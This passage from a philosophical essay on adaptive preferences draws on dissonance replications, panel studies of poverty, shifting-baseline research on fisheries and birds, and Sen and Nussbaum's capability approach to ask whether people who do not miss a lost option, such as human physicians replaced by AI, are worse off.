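This is a problem for anyone who thinks that people's indifference settles whether they have lost anything. The participants were sincere when they said that success would not mean much to them, and they would have kept saying so if nobody had given them the score. A subjective welfarist could answer that they were no worse off while they did not care. But the forecast and the later experience are both the person's own judgments, so anyone who defers to such judgments needs a reason to prefer the forecast when the two conflict. However, a test score is a small thing, and the episode lasted only as long as an experiment. Someone who has organised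 thirty years of life around not having children, for example, might not be as pleased to get what they once gave up.

### Doubts about cognitive dissonance

Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, on which Elster relied, has come into doubt in recent years. In one standard experiment, called induced compliance, researchers ask students to write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher fees. They remind some students that they are free to refuse and simply instruct the others to write. According to the theory, students who feel free can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they feel more discomfort and relieve it by moving their opinion towards the essay's position.

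Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 people. The 1983 experiment on which they modelled theirs had used 30, with ten in each group, and had reported a difference between groups of 2.4 standard deviations, which is enormous by the standards of social psychology. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary.)

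Some students wrote in favour of an unpopular policy after being reminded that they could refuse. Their opinions moved 1.00 point towards it on a nine-point scale. Students who were simply told to write moved 0.97 points, so the freedom to refuse made practically no difference, although the students had noticed it. A third group, which wrote about an unrelated topic, moved only 0.47 points, so arguing against one's own opinion did have some effect.

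That remaining effect might be due to dissonance, or the students may have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments. Students who wrote against their own opinion reported more discomfort than the third group, but among students who were free to refuse, those who felt most uncomfortable ended up liking the policy least. This counts against dissonance, because if they had changed their minds to relieve discomfort, we would expect the most uncomfortable students to like the policy most.

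Critics replied that the experiment had not made the second group feel unfree. Those students rated their freedom to refuse at 4.4 out of 9, close to the middle of the scale, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that several earlier experiments had reported the expected result even though their supposedly unfree students felt freer than that. They also listed about a hundred earlier induced-compliance studies, most with fewer than 25 people per group. They agreed with the critics that one failed replication doesn't disprove the theory. But the failure does weaken the case for relying on the old experiments.

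Another standard experiment, the free-choice experiment, is closer to the fable because it involves giving something up. People rate a set of objects, choose between two that they rated about the same, and then rate everything again. The chosen object's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls. For half a century, psychologists took this as proof that people talk themselves into their choices. In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences have changed.

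Suppose a woman rates two prints 6 each, although she likes the seascape a little more than the portrait. Her ratings are rough, and the first round hid the difference. She then picks the seascape because she likes it more. In the second round her ratings happen to be more accurate, and she gives the seascape a 7 and the portrait a 5. The gap between the ratings has grown, but her choice only revealed which print she preferred from the start.

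Researchers have since designed experiments that remove this error. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined the results of 43 such experiments, with 2,191 participants. It reported an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations and found no sign that selective publication of positive results had inflated it. So people do seem to value options somewhat less after turning them down.

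Not every experiment has found that choosing changes preferences. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) ran an online experiment in Britain with lotteries that paid real money. People first chose between a lottery and an alternative that was randomly set to be plainly better or plainly worse, so chance determined who rejected the original lottery and who accepted it. When they later chose between that lottery and a new one, those who had rejected it picked it almost exactly as often as those who had accepted it. But Alós-Ferrer and Granic point out that dissonance theory concerns choices with a real trade-off, which they did not test, since turning down a plainly worse lottery means giving up nothing of value. Their result and Enisman's can therefore both be right.

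Even if the free-choice effect is real, it may not apply to people who inherit fewer options. Someone who turned down the portrait has a decision to justify, but smokers in Ontario and Republicans who expected a Gore presidency had made no such decision. This is why Kay and colleagues combined dissonance with the theory that people are motivated to see existing arrangements as legitimate. The field studies do not depend on the essay experiments, so their findings hold even if dissonance theory fails. But without a secure explanation of why people come to view things they cannot change more favourably, it is hard to predict how far their views will shift, or on which things.

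### What happens over years

Panel surveys can follow people for much longer than experiments can. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014) summarise earlier research showing that people's satisfaction recovers after many life events, but not while they are unemployed. Among people still out of work, those who lost their jobs years ago are no more satisfied than those who lost them recently. One group of economists found that Germans adapted completely to changes in income within four years, but not at all to changes in occupational prestige.

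The evidence on disability is divided. In a 2007 study, the psychologist Richard Lucas followed 679 people in a German panel and 272 in a British one who became disabled. Their satisfaction dropped by a moderate to large amount and recovered very little in the following years. In 2008, the economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated from British data that people regained between 30 and 50 percent of the satisfaction they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was.

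Clark and colleagues asked whether people get used to being poor. They used a survey in which almost 54,000 people in Germany rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 between 1985 and 2012. They counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60 percent of the national median. In the 8,115 cases where they could see someone become poor, they compared that person's satisfaction beforehand with their satisfaction in each year of poverty.

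Satisfaction fell by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points when people became poor, and it stayed down. If people had been adapting, the drop would have shrunk each year. For men it did not shrink, and in some later years it was larger than in the first. Women who had been poor for five years or more did recover somewhat, but the recovery came from those who were at least 60 when they became poor, and it may reflect recovery from widowhood.

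Satisfaction scores rarely move much, so a few tenths of a point is a meaningful difference. The researchers also estimate that a person is about 0.35 points less satisfied when their income is half the poverty line than when they are not poor, which is about as large as the drop after separating from a spouse.

Clark and colleagues also tested three other explanations for their result. Allowing for the depth of poverty, which might have increased over time and hidden some adaptation, made no difference. Unemployment probably wasn't the real cause, since fewer than a tenth of the cases began with a lost job. Satisfaction recovered more in those cases than in others, probably because people found work again. Finally, satisfaction still failed to recover when the researchers left out the shorter spells of poverty. They checked this because the most resilient people might both adapt and escape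 poverty quickly, leaving only those who can't adapt to be counted in later years.

This is the best evidence against a sweeping version of step 2. People don't adapt to everything, and some deprivations keep hurting for as long as anyone has measured. But Clark and colleagues had to leave out everyone who was already poor when they joined the survey, because they couldn't tell how long those people had been poor. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the people most likely to have adapted, including those who had been poor since childhood. The people who remained had recently been better off, and their real income had fallen by more than 40 percent on average.

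They were also poor in a rich country, among neighbours who had what they lacked, whereas no one in the Plastic Trees World has a neighbour with a garden. Poverty also hurts in ways that have little to do with wanting things, since a cold flat is unpleasant even to a tenant who has never known a warm one. Losing the option of a human physician would cause no such discomfort if machines cured everyone. The German results are therefore a better guide to narrower worlds that leave people cold or hungry than to comfortable ones.

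### When an 8 stops meaning what it did

A recovery in scores does not always mean that people feel better. People decide for themselves what a 10 means, and they may change their minds after a misfortune. Clark and colleagues note that if this change takes time, scores will recover even though people feel no better.

Some invented numbers for the physician illustrate this. Suppose we could measure how well her life goes on a fixed scale, and she rates it out of ten as a share of the best life she can imagine. At first her life is worth 80 and the best she can imagine is 100, so she reports an 8. When the hospital switches to AI, her life drops to 40 and she reports a 4. Three years later her life is still worth 40, but she has forgotten what it was like to solve a baffling case on her own, and the best life she can now imagine is worth only 50. Forty is eight tenths of 50, so she reports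 an 8 again. A colleague whose life really had returned to 80 would give the same answers.

The usual statistical methods do not solve this problem. Clark and colleagues compared each person only with themselves, which corrects for some people habitually giving higher ratings than others but cannot detect a person who becomes more generous over time. Their own finding is still fairly secure, because lower standards would have made the poor appear to have adapted, and they did not appear to. The partial recovery after disability is less certain, because lower standards might explain some of it.

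Researchers can ask people to rate their earlier lives by the standards they use now. If the physician said that her old life would rate above the top of the scale by her present standards, that would show her standards had changed. But she would have to remember her old life accurately, and the smokers in Ontario misreported their own habits within days of a change in the law.

### When the option comes into view

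If people don't want something only because they have never seen anyone have it, showing it to them should make them want it. The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster studied such a case in *The Power of TV* (2009), as cable television spread through rural India. Cable brought programmes about city families in which women lived very differently from most village women. Jensen and Oster interviewed the same people over three years, during which some villages got cable and others did not. Where cable arrived, women became less likely to say it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons to daughters. They also reported more say over their own lives and had fewer children.

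Women might have given different answers because they had learned from television which answers sounded respectable. The fall in births is harder to explain that way. But cable companies did not choose villages at random, and villages that were already changing may have got cable sooner. Jensen and Oster looked for differences in trend before cable arrived and argued that these did not account for the results.

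A later study avoided that difficulty because a 1993 Indian law required randomly selected village councils to have a woman as leader. Lori Beaman and colleagues, in *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (2012), surveyed adolescents and their parents in 495 villages. Both groups had higher ambitions for boys than for girls. But in villages where a woman had led the council for two terms, the gap was 25 percent smaller among parents and 32 percent smaller among adolescents than in villages that had never had to reserve the post for a woman. Girls in the villages led by women had also caught up with boys in schooling.

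These findings support step 2 but also limit what follows from it. The girls in villages without a female leader did want less, as the objection predicts. But their modest ambitions depended on what they had seen, and a few years of seeing a woman lead were enough to raise them, without any argument about what makes a good life. If the contentment of adapted successors is equally fragile, it may last only as long as they see no alternative.

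The television study allows a less flattering interpretation. The programmes may have created new wants, much as Krieger thought advertising had taught Americans to want wilderness, rather than uncovered wants that village women would have had all along. A survey taken before and after cable arrived cannot distinguish the two. The distinction matters a good deal for the wish to live like a family in a Delhi soap opera, but hardly at all for the ban on beating, because a woman who does not object to being beaten is still hurt by it.

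### People with nothing to rationalise

Almost everyone in these studies had once had what they now lacked, or at least knew what it was. The German poor had recently had more money, and the smokers had sat on the patios. They resemble the physician, but the objection is strongest for her granddaughter.

If the granddaughter prefers machines, Elster's mechanism does not explain why, and the results for voters with no party suggest that rationalisation in general does not either.

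The most likely reason is familiarity. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe the mere exposure effect, a well-replicated finding that people come to like things simply because they have encountered them before. The effect doesn't require frustration or loss, so it could work on someone who grew up with machines and has never met a human doctor. But it would only explain why she likes the machines. It gives no reason to expect her to dislike or ignore a human doctor if she met one, and the girls in the Indian villages quickly took to their own alternative.

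Panel surveys could not settle the matter, however long they ran. They could record the granddaughter's satisfaction every year from the age of 16, but she would have no score from before the option disappeared, because she was born afterwards. Her grandmother's score from before the switch would be no substitute, since the two may use the scale differently. Researchers could ask the granddaughter directly whether she misses being treated by a human being, but by then they would have grown up with the machines too and might not think to ask.

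## What does environmental history show about losses no one remembers?

In a one-page essay in 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed that people who catch or study fish tend to treat the stocks they found at the start of their careers as the natural state of the sea, and to judge later losses against them. Their successors start with fewer fish and do the same. This is a shifting baseline, a standard of what is normal that slips because each generation measures change from what it first knew. Soga and Gaston explain in their research review, *Shifting baseline syndrome*, that people gradually get used to the disappearance of whole species in this way.

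Others had noticed the pattern before Pauly named it. In *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023) quote H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official who in 1903 studied fishers' answers when asked whether Murray cod were as plentiful as ever or getting scarcer. The answers changed so steadily with the men's age that Dannevig thought they plainly showed "how matters are drifting".

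The psychologist Peter Kahn applied the idea beyond fishing, to people in general. Kahn (2026), in *Environmental Generational Amnesia*, argues that people form their idea of a normal natural world from their childhood surroundings. If those surroundings get worse with each generation, each one regards a poorer world as normal and doesn't notice what has been lost. The granddaughter who has only known medical machines would have formed her idea of a normal hospital in the same way.

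Panel surveys could not settle her case, but environmental researchers can sometimes compare what people believe about the past with bird counts or photographs of fish.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose a fisherman of 70 remembers abundant grouper and one of 25 thinks catches have barely changed. The younger man may be unaware of a real decline, but the older man may be exaggerating how plentiful the fish were, or the two may fish in different waters. Sarah Papworth and colleagues therefore proposed two conditions in 2009 for identifying such ignorance. The environment must really have changed, and people's beliefs about the change must differ in a way that fits the record.

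Papworth and colleagues also distinguished generational amnesia, in which the young never knew the earlier conditions, from personal amnesia, in which people forget what they saw themselves. If older people's accounts are closer to the record than younger people's, that points to generational amnesia. Someone who lived through a decline but believes that things were always as they are now probably has personal amnesia. The granddaughter could have only generational amnesia, while the physician had personal amnesia when she forgot what it was like to solve a baffling case on her own.

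Studies of this kind mostly measure what people believe about the past, and seldom what they want. Someone may know that sparrows were once common in their street and not care, and someone who has never heard of the local otters might still be delighted to see one. The studies are therefore good evidence about losses that people don't know of, which is one way for a loss to go unmissed, but weaker evidence that people's preferences have adapted.

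### Fishers who never saw the big fish

In 2005, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published the best-known early test, conducted in Mexico's Gulf of California. They asked 108 fishers from three generations which species and fishing sites had once been plentiful and were now depleted. Old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young ones. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Old fishers had spent more days at sea, but that could hardly account for so large a gap. Few young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, even though men who had seen them were still alive.

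Independent evidence confirms that the fish had declined, as the older fishers said. According to Soga and Gaston, the upper Gulf's fishery resources fell by 60 percent or more over 50 years. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Study Reveals Impacts of Fisheries on Gulf of California Coastal Marine Ecosystems* reports that sharks and several kinds of large grouper were among the most important catches in the 1970s but had become rare by 2000.

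Researchers have found similar differences by age in Indonesia, Tanzania and the Bolivian Amazon. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that in Arraial do Cabo, a Brazilian fishing town, 73 percent of the older beach-seine fishers, who haul their nets in from the shore, said that people had overfished a certain shark. Beginners thought the shark was naturally rare. As the prized species declined, the town's fishers also turned to fish that had once been unimportant or used only as bait, and these became their main catch. A beginner who hopes to catch plenty of these fish has a preference that fits the smaller range of options left.

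*Fishers' Perceptions of Fishing Dynamics and Socio-environmental Threats in Coastal Protected Areas*, a recent study from northeastern Brazil, cautions that fishers' perceptions are also interpretations. Two fishers may know the same facts about a reef and disagree about how badly it is doing. This caution is fair for questions such as whether a stock is "overexploited", but it matters much less when researchers ask whether someone has ever heard of an animal.

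Samuel Turvey and a team of Chinese and British researchers asked that question along the Yangtze in 2008. A survey two years earlier had found no trace of the baiji, a freshwater dolphin that featured in legends throughout the region. The population of Chinese paddlefish, which could grow to seven metres and may have been the world's largest freshwater fish, had collapsed in the 1980s. Mongabay (2020) reported that researchers considered the species extinct.

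Turvey, Barrett and colleagues (2010), in *Rapidly Shifting Baselines in Yangtze Fishing Communities and Local Memory*, studied how much of this the fishing villages remembered. According to Mongabay's *Even megafauna can be quickly forgotten* (2010), they interviewed 599 people aged 22 to 90, using photographs, local names and descriptions as prompts. Nine in ten had heard of the baiji and two in three of the paddlefish. But among those who started fishing after 1996, more than 70 percent had never heard of the paddlefish and 23 percent of the baiji. Turvey described old men explaining how to catch a paddlefish on long-lines or cook a baiji, while a man of 30 or 40 sitting a few metres away had no idea what they were talking about.

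The paddlefish was commercially important until the 1980s, so local people forgot a major source of food within a generation. Mongabay suggests that they forgot it faster than the baiji dolphin because conservationists had campaigned for the dolphin and ignored the fish. But the paddlefish also became scarce earlier, while observers recorded a baiji as late as 2002, so timing may explain the difference equally well.

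Turvey limited his conclusion to "certain cultural environments". The old men in his story had plenty to tell, but the younger ones had evidently not heard it. Elsewhere older people do pass on what they know. Mongabay's *Birds are changing and indigenous memory is the longest record we have* (2026) describes how memories in Indigenous communities suggest a decline in the body mass of local birds. In such places memory can supply a record that scientists lack. The article also describes the loss of such knowledge through "biocultural hysteresis", researchers' term for a process in which people's knowledge of their environment and their ability to manage it decline together.

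### Garden birds and the people who count them

Britain is a good place to test the idea because volunteers have counted its birds for decades. Papworth and colleagues surveyed residents of a Yorkshire village about common birds and found that younger people knew less than older ones about how the birds' numbers had changed over 20 years.

In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), Lizzie Jones and colleagues surveyed 330 people online about ten species, including the blue tit, the goldfinch and the house sparrow, and compared the answers with long-term data from the British Trust for Ornithology. Older people's beliefs about the past matched the data significantly better than younger people's. The researchers also found signs that a shifted baseline makes people see less need to protect a declining species.

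However, the ability to recognise particular birds by sight predicted people's understanding of the trends better than age did, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020). People with this skill said they had learned from experience or from books. A 20-year-old who has studied birds can therefore know more about the sparrows of 1980 than a 60-year-old who has not, which suggests that people can learn about losses that happened before they were born. The granddaughter could likewise learn a good deal about human physicians by reading. That knowledge might not make her want one, and the bird surveys did not include a question about whether people missed the sparrows.

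Jones and colleagues then examined how managers of British nature reserves judged bird populations. In *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021), they reported only small effects of experience. When the managers set priorities among six species, they showed signs of generational amnesia for only one, in the form of a "lifting baseline", a standard that rises when conditions improve. The researchers concluded that the syndrome might be a smaller threat to conservation management than people had first thought.

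This is the most important result against the general claim. Expertise alone does not explain it, since Pauly's fisheries scientists were experts too, but the reserve managers may have had better records. Soga and Gaston cite an analysis showing that most European schemes for monitoring wildlife began only late in the twentieth century, when human pressure on nature had already passed half its present level. A manager can look up what a reserve held after monitoring began, but for earlier years even an expert depends on scattered documents and other people's stories. The managers might therefore be right about the past 30 years but as ignorant as everyone else about the past 200.

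### The same price for a smaller fish

None of these studies measured how much people enjoyed what was left. The marine ecologist Loren McClenachan came closer to doing so by studying holiday photographs from Key West, Florida, where charter boats took up to 75 passengers at a time to fish around the coral reefs. After each trip, the crew hung the biggest fish on a board at the dock, and passengers posed beside them. Whoever had caught the largest usually won a small pool of money. One professional photographer took pictures of these displays from 1956 to 1985.

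For *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, McClenachan (2009) photographed the catch in 2007 and measured 1,275 fish across the new and older photographs. The display boards had stayed the same height, so she used them for scale, then estimated each fish's weight from its length.

| | 1956–1960 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight of a trophy fish | 19.9 kg | 2.3 kg |
| Average length of a trophy fish | 91.7 cm | 42.4 cm |
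| Average length of a shark on the board | 195 cm | 91 cm |

Large groupers made up two thirds of the early catch by weight, and in 2007 nearly three quarters of the trophies were small snappers. Part of the change is due to the law, which since the 1990s has forbidden anglers to keep two of the largest grouper species. But the average trophy had shrunk significantly even when McClenachan left out all protected species. The boats still visited much the same reefs, within about an hour of the dock.

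Many photographs also showed the advertised price of a trip. After adjusting for inflation, McClenachan found that it had stayed between $40 and $48 a day for half a century. Government surveys from 1982 to 2006 recorded no significant fall in the number of trips or in the number of passengers per trip. McClenachan had expected smaller fish to mean lower fares or fewer passengers, and took the result as a sign that the baseline had shifted among people who fish for sport.

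This example is strong support for the view that later generations aren't harmed by such losses if they are content. The passenger who poses with a snapper in 2007 has paid as much for the trip as his grandfather did, and may be just as proud of his catch. If we judge by what people will pay for, he seems to have lost nothing.

The fares don't fully support that conclusion. A fare shows that a trip was worth at least that much to the people who bought it, and passengers in 1957 might have paid double for a day that ended with a two-metre shark. Fares also depend on fuel, wages and competition. The passenger surveys began only in 1982, after the average trophy had already shrunk to about 60 centimetres, so they would not include any customers who had given up earlier. McClenachan did not interview passengers, and she wrote that her observations about the trade needed further analysis. Some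 passengers may have come for the sun and the beer and never cared much about the size of the fish.

### Weather that stops being news

The studies so far compare generations, but people can also change their idea of normal within a few years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly this happens with weather. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, made between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those about weather in each county each week. They then compared those counts with how far the week's temperature departed from the local average for the same week in 1981–1990.

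People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But after more than five years in a row of the same unusual cold, they no longer remarked on it. By one estimate, people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, and the most recent of those years count most. People lost interest in unusual heat even faster, though the estimates for heat are less precise.

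People might have stopped talking about the weather because they had adapted, by buying warmer coats or getting used to the cold, and it no longer bothered them. Or they might merely have stopped being surprised by it. To find out which, Moore and colleagues used software to score the words in posts unrelated to the weather as positive or negative. Posts became more negative in extreme cold and in extreme humid heat, even where people had lived with such conditions for five to ten years. Frances Moore said in an account published by UC Davis that "extreme temperatures still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it".

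Word counts are a crude guide to mood, Twitter users are not typical of the population, and the researchers followed counties, whose residents change. Still, the method has an advantage over satisfaction surveys, in which people may lower their standards without noticing, as the physician did. Someone who posts about football on a freezing day isn't rating anything, so a change in what they expect of the weather is less likely to hide how they feel.

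The result fits what Clark and colleagues found among the German poor. People can get used to a condition, in that it no longer surprises them, and still be hurt by it.

### How small losses add up

Lower standards matter more because losses continue across generations, and each generation measures its own loss from the level it inherited. In the following invented example, a bay starts with 1,000 large fish and loses half its stock during each working life.

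| Generation | Fish at start of career | Fish at end of career | Loss that this generation sees | Loss since the first generation began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 500 | 250 | 50% | 75% |
| Third | 250 | 125 | 50% | 87.5% |

Suppose all three generations have the same attitude and would close the fishery if they saw the stock fall by 60 percent. None of them sees such a fall, so none of them acts, and seven eighths of the fish disappear. If the third generation regrets the decline it has seen and tries to restore the bay of its youth, it will aim for 250 fish and consider the restoration a success at a quarter of the original number.

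Soga and Gaston describe three ways in which forgetting past environmental conditions can lead to further decline. People used to a poorer environment tolerate more damage because they compare it only with what they have known. Their idea of a healthy environment also changes. And officials who don't know what the environment was like in the past set targets that are too low, meet them, and become complacent. In each case the environment is likely to get worse, and the next generation then grows up with a still lower standard.

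Their example of a changed ideal comes from north-central Arizona, where people kept fire out of the ponderosa pine forests for a century and the forests grew much denser as a result. When Ostergren and colleagues asked residents about thinning the trees or burning them under controlled conditions, those who lived near the forests were less willing to agree than others. The researchers inferred that these nearby residents were used to thick forest and found it hard to see a heavily thinned one as healthy. If so, they not only lacked knowledge of the earlier forest but had come to prefer the altered one. But people who live beside a forest also have the most to fear from smoke and escaped controlled fires, so the inference is far from certain.

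Low targets are easier to document. People have exploited the Dogger Bank, a shallow part of the North Sea, since before the sixteenth century, and its fish have long been in decline. Yet the officials who planned its protection based their targets only on present-day data. According to an essay in The Solutions Journal, laws often require managers to rebuild a fish stock to its level about 20 years earlier, when it was already depleted. According to the same essay, people who don't know that large animals were once common nearby may not miss them, and may be suspicious of anyone who proposes to bring them back. Alleway and colleagues note a related effect, in which people who see a species recover mistake it for an invader or think it has become too numerous.

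Warming could produce the same effect on a larger scale. Moore and colleagues applied their estimate of how fast people adjust to projections of the American climate under high emissions. Temperatures climb steeply through the century when measured from a fixed starting point, but most years would seem barely warmer than usual to people comparing them with what they remember of the previous few years, and about a quarter would seem cooler.

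Most of these feedbacks are plausible, but researchers have yet to trace one from beginning to end. Alleway and colleagues, who want wider use of the concept, concede that there is little evidence about why baselines shift across a society or why people fail to notice. To show that forgetting causes further damage, researchers would have to compare places that had lost the same amount but differed in how well people remembered the loss. The Gulf of California might have lost its groupers even if every young fisher had known the full history of the decline, since each still had to earn a living and could not protect the stock alone.

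There is better evidence that remembering a loss can change what people do. Oyster reefs once lined much of southern Australia's coast, but they were destroyed so completely that people forgot they had existed. After researchers reconstructed the loss from historical records, governments and private donors began to pay for new reefs. Alleway and colleagues counted more than 40 restoration projects due in five states by 2023. Information alone may not always have this effect, but girls in Indian villages where a woman led the council raised their ambitions in a similar way.

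Accounts of decline can also mislead, because each has to choose a starting point. McClenachan stresses that commercial crews had already fished the reefs before 1956, taking sharks in the 1930s and 1940s and large groupers since at least the 1880s. Alleway and colleagues criticise researchers who start from a "pristine" nature without people. They argue that such nature seldom existed and that colonisers used the idea to justify taking land from Indigenous communities who had looked after it for centuries. Soga and Gaston agree that no single baseline is correct.

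Trophy fish weighed 19.9 kilograms on average in one period and 2.3 in another, and we can measure that difference without treating either period as the correct baseline. Someone defending the contentment of later generations may argue that every baseline is arbitrary, so a critic who mourns the reef of 1956 is only attached to what an earlier generation grew up with. We can't determine from the records which of the two reefs people ought to have, or whether those who live with the second are worse off.

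### What silence can and cannot show

The field studies do undermine one common inference, that if nobody complains, nothing has been lost. Young fishers on the Yangtze do not complain about the missing paddlefish, but they would be just as silent if the river had never contained any, so their silence doesn't show whether the river lost them. A planner who waits for complaints before protecting something will also tend to hear fewer as time passes, because the people who could have complained are dying.

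But the objection is that people are no worse off without something they don't miss, even if it really has gone, and a defender of this view can cite the same studies. They show that many people are wrong about history, but someone can be wrong about the history of grouper and still live well. On this view, only the old fishermen have suffered a loss, because they remember it and regret it. Soga and Gaston regard a weaker demand for restoration as a danger, but the defender would call it a sensible response to what people now want, since money spent on bringing back an animal nobody misses could go to something they do miss.

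How well this reply works depends on whether people feel the effects of the loss. In Turvey's interviews, more than 90 percent of the fishermen did not want their children to fish for a living. According to official figures, the river's annual catch fell by 77 percent between the 1950s and the 1990s. A young man who had never heard of a paddlefish could still be poor because the river no longer held enough fish. He wanted a better income and did not get it, so even a subjective welfarist must count him as worse off, although he could not trace his poverty to a decline that began before he was born. The same is true of Americans whose mood sinks in a cold spell that they no longer find unusual.

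The objection fails by its own standard in cases like these, and there may be many of them. Scripps reports that depletion forced fishers in the Gulf of California to travel farther from their villages. A young fisher there might resent the long trip every morning and assume that fishing had always required it. Similarly, if machines missed a disease that a good human physician would have caught, the granddaughter's friends might die of it and nobody would blame the disappearance of the physicians. Asking people what they miss is therefore not enough to tell whether a narrower world makes them worse off. Researchers also need to compare people's incomes, health and moods with the record of how people lived before.

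Other losses may have no such effects. As far as anyone knows, the Key West passengers of 2007 were not poorer, sicker or gloomier because their trophies were small. British children who grow up with fewer sparrows may be no worse off by any measure a survey could include. The baiji is a harder case because so much else vanished with it. But suppose the Yangtze's ordinary fish recovered, and the young man earned enough to want his son to follow him. He would then have what he wanted from the river, and would still never have heard of the dolphin. Whether its absence could still harm him depends on what counts as harm, which more interviews on the river could not settle.

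## Can people who are content still be badly off, as Nussbaum and Sen argue?

A young fisherman who has never heard of the baiji may get everything he wants from the Yangtze. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen would say that the fisherman's life may still lack something. In 1979 Sen proposed judging how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, and he and Nussbaum developed it into the capability approach. If they are right, step 1 of the objection is false, because there is more to being well off than getting what one prefers.

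### What a capability is

Sen starts from "functionings", which are states and activities such as being well nourished, having shelter or cycling to work. A person's capability is the set of valuable functionings that are really open to them, whether or not they take them up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* illustrates the difference with a person who is fasting and one who is starving. Their bodies may be in the same state, but the fasting person could choose to eat, and so has a capability the starving person lacks.

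Only valuable options count towards capability, so adding options doesn't always add capability. A tenth brand of washing powder adds hardly any. Sen also holds that wiping out malaria in a region expands the capability of the people there, even though they can no longer choose to live in a malarial area. People in a later world can therefore lack some of the options people had in an earlier one without being worse off in Sen's sense.

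Sen used the example of a bicycle to explain why he measured neither possessions nor pleasure. A bicycle gives most people transport, but someone without legs can't ride it, so a list of what he owns would make him seem better off than he is. Even if the bicycle delights him, he still can't get around on it, and he might well value transport if he could have it. The example is useful because he plainly lacks something, even though his delight is real and nobody has manipulated him.

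Sen argues that satisfaction is an especially poor guide when people have come to terms with hardship. In 1985 he wrote of landless labourers, overworked servants and subjugated housewives whose deprivation hardly shows in what they want or how happy they are. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, adds that a government that aims at satisfaction is trying to put its citizens in a certain state of mind, and may neglect their freedom to act for themselves. This objection would hold even if nobody adapted to hardship.

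### Healthy by their own account

Sen supported his claim about adaptation with health surveys. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum repeats his figures from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the great Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6 percent described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 percent of widows did, and none chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two words. Yet widows in India tended to be worse fed and less healthy than most people.

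Sen thought that the widows had accepted their deprivation. Nussbaum points out that the widowers may also have been unusually discontented, since they had lost the wives who had looked after them. On either explanation, the answers are a bad guide to who needed a doctor. But the contrast between reported and actual health depends on what was generally true of Indian widows, and it would be more convincing if physicians had examined the people who answered.

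In the *British Medical Journal* in 2002, Sen made a similar comparison between Indian states. People in Kerala had the longest life expectancy in India, about 74 years, but also reported by far the most illness. People in Bihar had short lives, poor schools and poor clinics, but reported very little illness. Sen argued that people with more schooling and better medical care are more likely to recognise that they are ill.

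Other researchers have had mixed results. In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, S. V. Subramanian and colleagues tested Sen's view on national survey data and found the opposite of what it would predict, since Indians with no education reported more ill health than the most educated. But *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although the poor die younger. This conflict may arise partly because schooling and wealth are different measures of disadvantage. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared people's answers with their diagnostic test results and found that the answers greatly understated high blood pressure and lung disease.

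These findings are a good reason not to plan a health service by asking people how they feel, but they are weaker evidence against subjective welfarism. A man who doesn't know he has high blood pressure has not come to prefer it. He presumably wants to be healthy and wrongly believes he is, so a subjective welfarist can already count him as badly off. The Bengal widows are a better example for Sen if they knew they felt weak and had stopped thinking of it as something to complain about, but we can't tell that from a survey with a choice of three or four words.

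### Vasanti, Jayamma and the village without clean water

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, discusses women who seemed to accept bad conditions. She wants to defend universal standards for how governments should treat women, and she admits that such standards conflict with many preferences women have had about their own lives. Her book gives the cases in full.

Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad, but also part of a wife's lot. She eventually left, and she now spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

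Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. At home, her husband spent his wages on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. She did not complain about either. According to Nussbaum, Jayamma knew that this was how things were and saw no point in being upset about what she couldn't change.

The third case is a village in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, where the women were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unsanitary, and they apparently felt no anger about their conditions. After a government consciousness-raising programme, they began to wash more often and keep flies off their food, and they protested to local officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked about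 the biggest change in their lives, they answered together, "We are cleaner now." She spoke to them after the programme, so her account of how they had felt before it depends on what people remembered.

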